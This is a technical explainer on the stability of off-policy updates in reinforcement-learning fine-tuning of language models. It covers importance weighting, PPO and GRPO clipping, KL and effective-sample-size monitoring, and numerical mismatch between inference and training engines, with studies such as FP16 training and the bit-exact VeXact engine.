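# Stability and validation of off-policy updates in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

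## Reinforcement learning fine-tuning and what makes an update off-policy

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training in which the model writes responses to prompts, a scoring procedure rates them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely. It follows pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce existing text. Developers use it when they can judge a finished response but cannot specify every word of a good one. For example, they can check whether a final answer is correct, whether a program passes its tests, or which of two replies a person prefers. OpenAI first used it at scale on a large language model with InstructGPT in 2022, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). PPO and GRPO are now the dominant algorithms.

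The textbook version of the method assumes that the responses come from exactly the model being updated. An update is *on-policy* if it meets this condition and *off-policy* otherwise. In large training systems, nearly all updates are off-policy to some degree. Off-policy updates save considerable compute because processors don't have to wait for new responses. They can also make a training run collapse, or produce a worse model without any sign of trouble in the usual training curves.

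### One round of training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the *state* is the prompt plus the text so far, the *action* is the next token, and the *policy* is the model itself, treated as a rule for assigning these probabilities. A *rollout* is one sampled response or, for a model that uses tools, one whole episode of calls and results.

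A round begins with an *inference engine*, software built for fast generation, which samples several responses to each prompt in a batch. A scorer then gives each response a reward, usually only at the end of the response. The scorer may be a second model trained on human preferences or a short program that checks the answer. The next step is to compute each response's *advantage*, which is how far its reward is above or below the expected reward for that prompt. If four responses to a maths problem earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their average is 0.5, so the correct ones have an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Finally, a *training engine*, separate software built for computing gradients, calculates how to change each weight and updates the weights. The inference engine loads the new weights and the next round starts. Runs often last for thousands or millions of batches, according to Lambert's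 textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### The REINFORCE gradient

The oldest form of the update, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Its goal is to maximize the average reward

$$J(\theta)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a prompt, p(x) for the chance that the trainer draws that prompt, and y for a response. The policy π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ produces y when given x, and R(x, y) is the reward. The gradient of this average is

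$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,s_\theta(x,y)\big],\qquad A(x,y)=R(x,y)-b(x),\qquad s_\theta(x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average over prompts and over responses sampled from the policy in its subscript. The *score* s_θ is the direction in weight space that increases the probability of y fastest. The factor A is the advantage, and b(x) is a baseline, such as the average reward on that prompt. The update therefore makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the training engine can compute its logarithm by adding up one term per token.

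The formula holds because the derivative of π is π times the derivative of log π. This makes the derivative of a sum of π·R over all possible responses an average over the model's own responses, which sampling can estimate. The baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, because the average derivative of log π is zero. This average is zero because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0.

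Both steps need y to come from π_θ. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, analyse what happens otherwise in a toy problem with three possible actions and samples from a fixed other policy. The average push on an action's logit (the raw score from which its probability is computed) equals the probability that the other policy chose it, times its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1 and the other policy chooses the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average reward is then 0.46, and the three pushes are −0.23, 0.176 and 0.054. The second-best action's logit rises more than three times as fast as the best one's because the other policy chose it more often. Since the pushes stay the same at every step, training ends with a policy that almost always takes the second-best action.

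### Where off-policy data come from

The *behavior policy* μ is the policy that generated a rollout. It can differ from the current policy π_θ for four reasons.

Generating text is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of rollouts. Lambert says one to four steps is common. Only the first step is on-policy, because each later step updates a model that already differs from the one that generated the rollouts.

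Asynchronous systems, which generate and train at the same time, add *policy lag*, or staleness, which is the number of weight updates between the policy that generated a rollout and the policy that trains on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that the trainer keeps updating the weights both while a rollout is being generated and while the finished rollout waits to be used, so lag builds up even if nobody deliberately stores old data. Some systems load new weights in the middle of a response, so a single rollout spans several versions of the model. Deliberately replaying old rollouts also creates lag, usually more of it.

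Even at zero lag, training and inference engines can give the same token different probabilities under the same weights, because they do their arithmetic with different low-level code and often at different precision. This is called *training–inference mismatch*. The average difference in a batch is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.0 for extreme tokens, which means that one engine gives the token a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0.

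Rollouts can also come from another model or another prompt. A developer may mix in demonstrations from a stronger model, or sample responses with an extra instruction in the prompt and then train the model on them with the instruction removed. In the second case, the update is off-policy even if the weights are identical, because sampling uses π_θ(y | x′), where x′ is the prompt with the instruction, while training uses π_θ(y | x). These two probabilities are not guaranteed to be close.

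A single run can combine all four. *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of a widely used training library, therefore splits the total gap into two parts. The first is between the policy that sampled the data and the policy at the start of the update, and the second is between the policy at the start of the update and the policy after each gradient step. The library corrects the two parts separately.

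### The importance weight

Statistics has a standard repair for samples from the wrong distribution. For any quantity f(y) that one wants to average under π_θ, multiply and divide by μ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f(y)]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)f(y)=\sum_y \mu(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}f(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[w(x,y)f(y)].$$

The factor w is the *importance weight*. For a response of T tokens it is a product of token ratios,

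$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything before it. A response that the current policy would produce twice as often as the behavior policy counts double. With f set to the advantage times the score, the weighted average is again the true gradient. The identity requires that μ give some probability to every response that π_θ can produce, because no weight can restore a response that never appears in the data. In episodes with tools, the probabilities of the tools' replies appear in both numerator and denominator and cancel, so the engines need to record only the model's own token probabilities. This bookkeeping is cheap: the training engine can score a finished response in a single pass, much faster than the inference engine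 can write it.

The exact weight is hard to use for long responses. If ρ_t is 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens, a disagreement of one percent per token, the weight of the response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If ρ_t is 0.99 throughout, the weight is about 1/23,000. The weights must average exactly 1 under the behavior policy, so a weight of 21,000 can occur at most once in 21,000 responses on average. Most batches contain no such response and the estimate appears stable, but when one does occur, it outweighs everything else in its batch. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct when averaged over endless repetitions, but each training step uses only one batch.

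According to Li and Liu (2025), the variance of the whole-response estimate can grow like (1 + χ²)ᵀ, where χ² is the variance of the ratio at a single token and T is the number of tokens. If χ² is 0.001, the ratio typically deviates from 1 by about 3 percent. The average squared weight is then about 2.7 at 1,000 tokens, which is tolerable, but about 22,000 at 10,000 tokens. Lambert gives 10,000 to 100,000 tokens as the range for answers to hard reasoning problems.

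An alternative to multiplying the ratios together is to weight each token's score by its own ratio, ρ_t. A ratio of 1.01 then stays 1.01 however long the response is. But this introduces *bias*, an error that more data will not remove, because ρ_t corrects for the choice of token t but not for the text before it, which the behavior policy wrote. A token keeps its full weight ρ_t even if the current policy would seldom have reached that prefix. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that token-level weights give an unbiased gradient for a surrogate objective, which is a linear approximation of the true objective around the behavior policy. Improving the surrogate is guaranteed to improve the true reward only near that policy.

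Li bounds the bias by a constant times T²Δ_max, where T is the response length and Δ_max is the largest gap between the two policies at any single token. The square arises roughly because the distribution of prefixes can drift by up to t times Δ_max by position t, and adding these errors over T positions gives a total proportional to T². Doubling the length of a response therefore quadruples the bound. Li and Liu conclude that the bias is tolerable when weight updates are the only source of the gap, since the algorithm can keep those small, but dangerous when mismatch between engines adds to it. Their bounds describe worst cases, so they show how the error can grow with length but give little indication of its size in a particular run.

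Most systems compromise by limiting the weights. *Truncation* caps a large weight at a constant, and *masking* discards the token or response. *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that both reintroduce bias into the estimate. The choice of limit can also favour certain responses. In Li's example, where the ratio is 1.1 per token, a ten-token response has a weight of 2.6, below a typical threshold, while a hundred-token response has a weight of 13,780, well above it. A system that rejects responses above the threshold will learn mainly from short answers, even if the long ones are just as good step for step. Han and Hu show that when weights are limited, adding the same constant to every reward changes the expected update, which it never does in the exact formula.

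### Clipping in PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, uses token-level ratios and puts a limit on how far they can drive an update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it so that a trainer could take many gradient steps on one batch. Its objective, which the optimizer maximizes, is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

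𝔼_t is the average over all tokens in the batch. A_t is the advantage at token t, which PPO estimates with a second network that predicts future reward. The ratio ρ_t(θ) compares the current policy with π_old, the policy at the start of the update. PPO assumes that π_old also generated the data. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit, where ε is a small constant, usually 0.2.

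When a token has a positive advantage, the objective is flat once the ratio reaches 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8. In every other case the ordinary update applies, even when this makes the update very large. If a token has a negative advantage and a ratio of 50, the minimum selects the unclipped term, and the token's update has fifty times its usual weight. PPO's clipping therefore limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability, but it does not cap importance weights in general.

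The original evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each, scored on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average score was −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best penalty on distance from the old policy averaged 0.74. The comparison shows that repeated steps on one batch need some restraint, but the networks had two layers of 64 units, so it doesn't show which restraint suits a language model.

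Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the variant that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It drops PPO's second network, which is typically about as large as the model itself, and compares responses to the same prompt with one another:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\Big],\qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\},$$

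$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

G is the number of responses to the prompt, J_i is the contribution of response i, |y_i| is its length in tokens, R_i is its reward, and ρ_{i,t} is the ratio at its token t. All tokens in a response share the advantage A_i. The last term, with strength β, penalizes distance from a reference policy π_ref, usually a frozen earlier copy of the model; many later recipes omit this term. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes a large advantage. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, compared with 1 for each correct response when half are correct. If all eight receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the prompt provides no reward signal.

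The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question and made a single update per batch. If the training engine computes both probabilities, the importance ratio is then exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can take effect when batches are reused or the sampling policy lags behind the one being trained. How much the ratio itself contributes is disputed. Yao and colleagues derive the group-relative update without assuming anything about where the responses came from, and they argue from their experiments that clipping contributes far more than the ratio to GRPO's stability. They add that their derivation does not guarantee convergence on arbitrary data, as the three-action example shows.

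### What engineers measure during a run

The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For tokens sampled from μ it is the average of log(μ/π_θ), and it is zero only when the two agree. Computing it over all possible responses is out of the question, so training software estimates it from the sampled tokens. Write r for the ratio π_θ/μ at one such token. Two estimators, both from Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*, are in common use:

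$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\log r.$$

The plain estimator k1 is unbiased but has high variance, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that it can be negative over a finite sample, although the true KL never is. The k3 estimator adds r − 1 to k1. This leaves the expected value unchanged because r averages 1 under μ, and it keeps every token's contribution non-negative because log r never exceeds r − 1. For r = 0.5, k1 is 0.69 and k3 is 0.19. For r = 100, k1 is −4.6 and k3 is 94.4, so a few tokens that have become much more likely can dominate a k3 curve. PyTorch's reference page for *k3 kl token estimate* warns that if the tokens were not sampled from μ, the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL.

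Small values of k3 can also be misleading. In the response with a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens, k3 averages 0.00005 per token, which looks like near-perfect agreement, but the weight of the whole response is 21,000.

*Entropy* measures how widely the policy spreads probability over the next token. At one position it is −Σ_v π_θ(v) log π_θ(v), where v runs over the vocabulary. Training logs usually report the average over positions. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens each have probability 0.5. If it falls towards zero, responses to the same prompt become nearly identical and get the same reward, so the group-relative advantage disappears. A sudden rise means the model is drifting towards random text.

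The *gradient norm* is the length of the gradient vector, calculated as the square root of the sum of its squared components. It measures the size of the weight update before the optimizer rescales it.

*Effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted samples that a weighted batch is worth. For B samples with weights w₁ to w_B,

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

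Equal weights give an effective sample size (ESS) of B, the batch size. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 97 give 100² / (1 + 1 + 1 + 9,409) = 10,000 / 9,412, or about 1.06, so the four samples are worth roughly one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stable Asynchrony* that, under mild conditions, the variance of the gradient estimate is about the variance of a single sample's gradient divided by the ESS, whatever the nominal batch size. Some libraries divide the ESS by B and report a fraction, as in Swift's documentation page *training inference mismatch*, which gives 0.27 for the same four samples. The ESS measures only how uneven the weights are within a batch. Four weights of 50 each would give a perfect score, and so would a batch that happened to miss all the rare responses with enormous weights.

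### Collapse and silent degradation

*Collapse* is a sharp and lasting fall in reward during training. Huang and colleagues recorded a typical case when training the open model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a policy lag of up to ten updates. The effective sample size declined and then dropped sharply, the KL divergence between the sampling policy and the current one rose steeply, and training reward fell along with accuracy on 500 held-out problems. In another of their runs, with tools and a lag of two, the gradient norm spiked briefly before the fall. Collapse wastes compute, but the people running the training can see it and restore an earlier checkpoint.

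*Silent degradation* is a loss of quality in the deployed policy (the model as the inference engine runs it for users and evaluators) that the monitored training signals do not show. *Training reward* is the average reward of the rollouts in the training batches, so it measures the behavior policy, often on prompts the model has seen before. If the rollouts lag by fifty updates, the reward curve shows how the model performed fifty updates ago. If they came from a prompt with an extra instruction, the curve shows how the model performs with that instruction, which users will not supply. The loss and the clipped objective are computed in the training engine, so they do not measure the model as the inference engine runs it.

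*Validation reward* is the average reward on held-out prompts, using fresh responses from the policy being tested. It can reveal a decline that doesn't show up in training reward, provided the test uses the same inference engine, numerical precision and prompt format as deployment. A test that generates responses with the training software, or keeps a helpful instruction in the prompt that deployment omits, measures a different policy from the one that will be deployed.

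## Training runs that fail because two programs disagree about the same weights

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities that two widely used programs compute for the same tokens: vLLM, an open-source inference engine, and FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel), a tool for training a model across many GPUs. Both programs held identical weights, but for some tokens vLLM computed a probability of 1 and FSDP computed a probability of 0.

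Popular training libraries pair programs of exactly these two kinds. The update that their users took for on-policy REINFORCE was therefore

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{vLLM}}(\theta)}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{FSDP}}(y,\theta)\big],$$

where η is the step size. With two programs in the formula, even the first gradient step on a fresh batch is off-policy.

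Yao and colleagues first suspected vLLM and patched it in two places. One patch made it return the adjusted probabilities it sampled from, which the version they used could not do. The other ran the model's last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, in 32-bit arithmetic. Yao, Liu and colleagues report in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026) that the patches helped but a gap remained.

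The size of the gap depends on the task. When Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was trained on hard mathematics problems, the largest difference for a single token was 1.0. For a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it was about 0.4. The gap may be negligible on easy tasks, such as GSM8K for the 32-billion-parameter model. Across 512 training prompts, the largest difference within a response grew with the response's length and with how differently the two engines split the model across GPUs.

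In a post a month later, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance described four training runs that had crashed. The runs used GRPO to teach Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns with tools. Each step used 1,024 rollouts (64 prompts with 16 responses each) and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Some runs made one update per batch and the others made four. In all four runs, the model learned normally for a while, then the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the model collapsed. The usual remedies did not help. Since the runs with one update per batch also failed, Liu and colleagues examined the software instead of the algorithm and found the gap between the engines. They have since revised the post to limit its claims to the runs that support them and to correct several derivations.

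Four runs with a large mismatch crashed, but this does not establish that the mismatch caused the crashes. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) points out that in multi-turn tool use, GRPO often collapses while PPO stays comparatively stable, which a numerical gap between engines does not explain. The paper attributes the collapse to what it calls lazy likelihood displacement, in which GRPO's updates let the likelihood of correct responses stagnate or fall along with that of wrong ones. To decide between such explanations, engineers need an experiment that removes the mismatch without changing the algorithm, and they can't build one until they know where the mismatch comes from.

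### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In another example, summing the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders produced 102 different totals.

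A language model computes very long sums in every layer. The GPU programs that do this, called *kernels*, can split a sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and combine the results. How they split it depends on what is fastest. A kernel handling many requests at once can give each processor core a whole sum, but with only a few requests that would leave some cores idle, so it splits each sum among several. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

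Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can answer the same prompt differently on a busy server because the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive, and the batch size can change the order in which kernels add numbers. Many engineers had blamed random timing, with whichever core finishes first adding its piece first, but the forward pass normally contains no such race, and the same batch gives the same result every time. The lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, always choosing the most probable token, and received 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

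That variation arises inside a single inference engine. A separate training engine adds more, because it processes all tokens of a finished response in parallel, whereas the inference engine generates them one by one, and each uses kernels tuned for its own job. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list further causes: the number of GPUs a sum is split across, merged operations that only one engine uses, additions whose order depends on thread timing, and different GPU models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, by the same group, addresses the GPU count by always adding in the same order within and across GPUs, which brought the difference between vLLM and FSDP to zero.

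How much a rounding difference changes a token's probability depends on how confident the model was. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact relation. If p is the training engine's probability for a token and q the inference engine's, then

$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},\qquad \varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

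If two engines' logits differ by 0.1 for one token and agree for all others, the ratio of the probabilities they assign to that token is 1.001 when its probability is 0.99 and 1.104 when its probability is 0.01. The same disagreement therefore moves the ratio about a hundred times further from 1 for the unlikely token. In measurements of an ordinary dense model, the differences between the engines' logits were small and bounded, about what rounding would produce. Mixture-of-experts models also showed some very large differences, because a tiny difference can send a token through different parts of the network.

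Small differences between the engines can still change which token is most probable when two are nearly tied. In one response by Qwen3-8B to a competition problem, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", its most probable token. The training engine gave the highest probability, 56 percent, to a colon followed by a line break.

The gap also changes during a run. *Beyond Precision* reports that the size of the gap depends on the weights reached during training, and that smaller updates suppress it. A small gap in the starting model may therefore be weak evidence that the gap will be small a thousand steps later.

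### What FP16 changes

If rounding causes the gap, finer rounding should shrink it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the number format. A 16-bit number uses one bit for its sign and divides the rest between an exponent, which sets the range, and a mantissa, which sets the precision. BF16, the standard format for training language models, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, while the older FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits. The next number after 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.00098 in FP16, so FP16 is eight times as fine.

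The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range. Its largest number is about 66,000, and very small gradients round to zero. The old remedy is *loss scaling*, in which the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then divides the gradients by that factor before updating the weights. BF16 became popular for pre-training because it doesn't need loss scaling. Qi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs the extra range much less, since pre-training has already settled how large the weights and activations are.

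Without further training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, scored about the same in both formats on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, with 29.9 percent in BF16 and 30.9 percent in FP16 when allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer. However, the mismatch between the two engines over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16, and in BF16 it got much worse as responses grew longer.

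The training runs tested algorithms on 1,460 problems from a mathematics dataset, selected by sampling 40 answers to each problem and keeping those that the model solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Since every problem was within the model's reach, a sound algorithm should bring accuracy on the training set close to 100 percent. Each batch had 64 problems with 8 responses each, and the trainer took four gradient steps on it.

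In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73 percent accuracy on the training problems in one training library and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. Only one of the methods that correct for the mismatch stayed stable in BF16. It discards whole responses that have a large importance weight, and it learned slowly, reaching 95 percent on the training problems and 34 percent on AIME 2024. In FP16, the basic policy gradient with an importance weight for the whole response, which is usually too noisy to use, beat every BF16 method. FP16 runs reached 99 percent on the training problems and 39 percent on AIME 2024, and the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. The advantage held for other models. For example, a 3-billion-parameter model from a different family became unstable after about 150 steps in BF16 but trained smoothly in FP16.

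Qi and colleagues call floating-point precision the root cause of the mismatch, but agreement between the engines seems to matter at least as much as how finely they round. In their own tests, keeping training in BF16 and raising only the inference engine to 32-bit precision made the run fully stable, though generation became nearly three times slower. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) shows that higher precision on one side alone can also create a mismatch, in a system that trains in 32-bit precision and generates in BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports more stable training when both engines use a coarse 8-bit format than when only the inference engine does. Changing the training format also changes how gradients are rounded, so the FP16 runs cannot separate that effect from the effect of the mismatch.

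Qi and colleagues describe a further problem they call the *deployment gap*. The weights that work best for the policy in the training engine may not be best for the deployed policy, and correcting the gradient does not remove this difference. They cite the lower scores of the stable BF16 run as evidence, but that run also learned slowly, so its scores may reflect unfinished learning as much as a deployment gap.

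### VeXact: removing only the mismatch

A cleaner test keeps the number format unchanged and makes the two engines compute identical results. Thinking Machines Lab did this in a small demonstration with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and mathematics problems. Without correction, the loss and the KL divergence between the engines both spiked around step 318, and reward collapsed. Training was smooth with importance weights, at a KL of around 0.001, and also with bitwise identical arithmetic, which kept the KL at exactly zero. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* compares matched and unmatched engines using Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K. Over 100 steps, reward was higher in the matched run, but that run was 2.4 times slower.

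*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, published in May 2026, uses longer runs and a larger model, and examines how the failures develop. The researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match FSDP's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine, and the kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The researchers then ran the same training with rollouts from ordinary vLLM and from VeXact, and they report that the mismatch was the only difference.

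The researchers started with REINFORCE, which uses each batch for a single update. This setup has no policy lag or clipping that could hide or distort the effect of the mismatch. The larger run trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. It used 64 GPUs and responses of up to 20,480 tokens, and they tested the model on AIME 2024 every 20 steps.

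The vLLM run improved at first but began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. Experiments with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, showed the same contrast between an unstable run and a stable one. These comparisons are much stronger evidence than the crashes at ByteDance because both runs used the same algorithm. They show that numerical disagreement is enough to ruin a run that would otherwise have succeeded, though other collapses may have different causes, and the rival account of GRPO's trouble with tools can still be right about other runs.

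Failures in the REINFORCE runs were easy to see because the loss and gradient norm became abnormal along with the reward. The warning signs were much less reliable under GRPO.

### What the monitors missed under GRPO

The denominator of GRPO's ratio is a token's probability under π_old, and software can get it in two ways. With *recomputation*, the training engine scores the finished response again under the old weights. With *bypass*, the trainer reuses the probabilities that the inference engine recorded while it was generating the response, which saves a pass through the model. The ratios are

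$$r^{\text{rec}}_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)},\qquad r^{\text{byp}}_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{rollout}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

The superscripts show which engine computed each probability, and every probability is conditional on the prompt and the text before token t. If both engines compute identical probabilities for the same weights, the two ratios are equal.

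The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B both ways on the 1,460 problems that Qi and colleagues had selected. VeXact held a training reward of about 0.93. Both vLLM runs failed, but they left different traces:

| | vLLM with recomputation | vLLM with bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped again after step 1,610 to nearly zero | Fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse to zero |
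| KL estimates (k1 and k3) | Nearly flat for the first 700 steps | Rose noticeably |
| Loss and gradient norm | The gradient norm spiked only after reward had already declined | No loss spike to match the fall in reward |

The KL curves stayed flat because, with recomputation, both probabilities in the ratio come from the training engine. The ratio measures how far the last few gradient steps have moved the weights and contains no information about the inference engine, which generated the responses. An engineer who relied on k1 or k3 would have seen normal-looking curves for about 700 steps while reward fell by half. The same estimators did respond under bypass, which puts the inference engine's probability in the denominator.

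The difference between the two engines' log-probabilities for the same token under the same old weights measures the mismatch more directly. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse in their runs, and suggest using it as an early warning. Calculating it requires probabilities from both engines. A trainer that uses recomputation already has one set and only needs to keep the other, which is recorded during generation.

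It is natural to expect rounding errors to point in random directions and to average out over the many thousands of tokens in a batch. The researchers checked this for recomputation. For each token that clipping left alone, they calculated

$$C(r_t)=-(r_t-1)A_t,$$

which is the token's contribution to the loss, shifted so that it is zero when the ratio is 1. The shift does not change the gradient. They evaluated C with each of the two ratios and looked separately at tokens with positive and negative advantage.

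With VeXact, the two versions matched. With vLLM, the version based on the inference engine's old probabilities stayed near zero, while the one based on recomputed probabilities differed by the sign of the advantage. The shift was larger, and positive, for tokens with negative advantage. By the formula, a positive C means that the token's ratio is above 1, so the training engine now gives the token a higher probability than before, although the update is supposed to make it less likely. Because the size of a token's effect on the update is proportional to its ratio, the error systematically weights good and bad responses differently. Averaging over more tokens cannot remove this error, and it can build up over many updates before any KL curve changes.

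Bypass avoids that error because its denominator is the policy that generated the data. But its gradient still describes how the weights affect the training engine's probabilities. When the two engines respond differently to the same change in weights, an update can improve the policy that FSDP computes but fail to improve, or worsen, the vLLM policy that generates the next batch of responses.

To test this explanation, the researchers recomputed the log-probabilities of tokens from earlier responses after an update. They then checked whether each had risen if the token's advantage was positive, or fallen if it was negative. Over the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, 17.3 percent of the changes went the wrong way. With VeXact, none did. This control matters because all tokens share the same weights, so a gradient step could push some of them in the wrong direction even when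 the engines agree perfectly.

The test takes little compute and gets closer to the deployed policy than the loss does, but it covers only ten steps on an easy dataset, long before any collapse. The percentage also counts a tiny wrong movement the same as a large one, so it does not measure how much of the learning was lost. The result supports the explanation for why bypass failed, but it does not establish that these errors together caused the fall in reward.

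### Truncated importance sampling and sequence rejection

Exact agreement requires special kernels, so most developers correct the update instead. Score centering and learning-rate decay are two ways of doing so. The most common ones use the ratio between the two engines' old probabilities,

$$c_t=\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\pi^{\text{rollout}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)},$$

which is 1 when the engines agree. Yao and colleagues proposed *truncated importance sampling*, or TIS, in which each token's loss gets the weight c_t up to a cap τ_tok:

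$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TIS}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(c_t,\tau_{\text{tok}})\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}\big(r^{\text{rec}}_t,A_t\big).$$

Here 𝓛_PPO is the negative of the clipped PPO objective for one token, so the optimizer minimizes it. Multiplying r^rec_t by c_t cancels the recomputed old probability and gives r^byp_t, so TIS restores the correct denominator when the weight is below the cap.

TIS also keeps clipping separate from the mismatch, which bypass does not. Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.2, the training engine gave it 0.3 under the same old weights, and the current policy gives it 0.33. The policy has moved by 10 percent, so r^rec is 1.1, inside PPO's usual limit of 1.2. The bypass ratio is 0.33/0.2, or 1.65. If the advantage is positive, bypass clips the token and it contributes no gradient. Bypass would clip it even before the first gradient step, when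 the policy has not moved, because the ratio is already 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. With TIS, the token is not clipped and gets a weight of 1.5.

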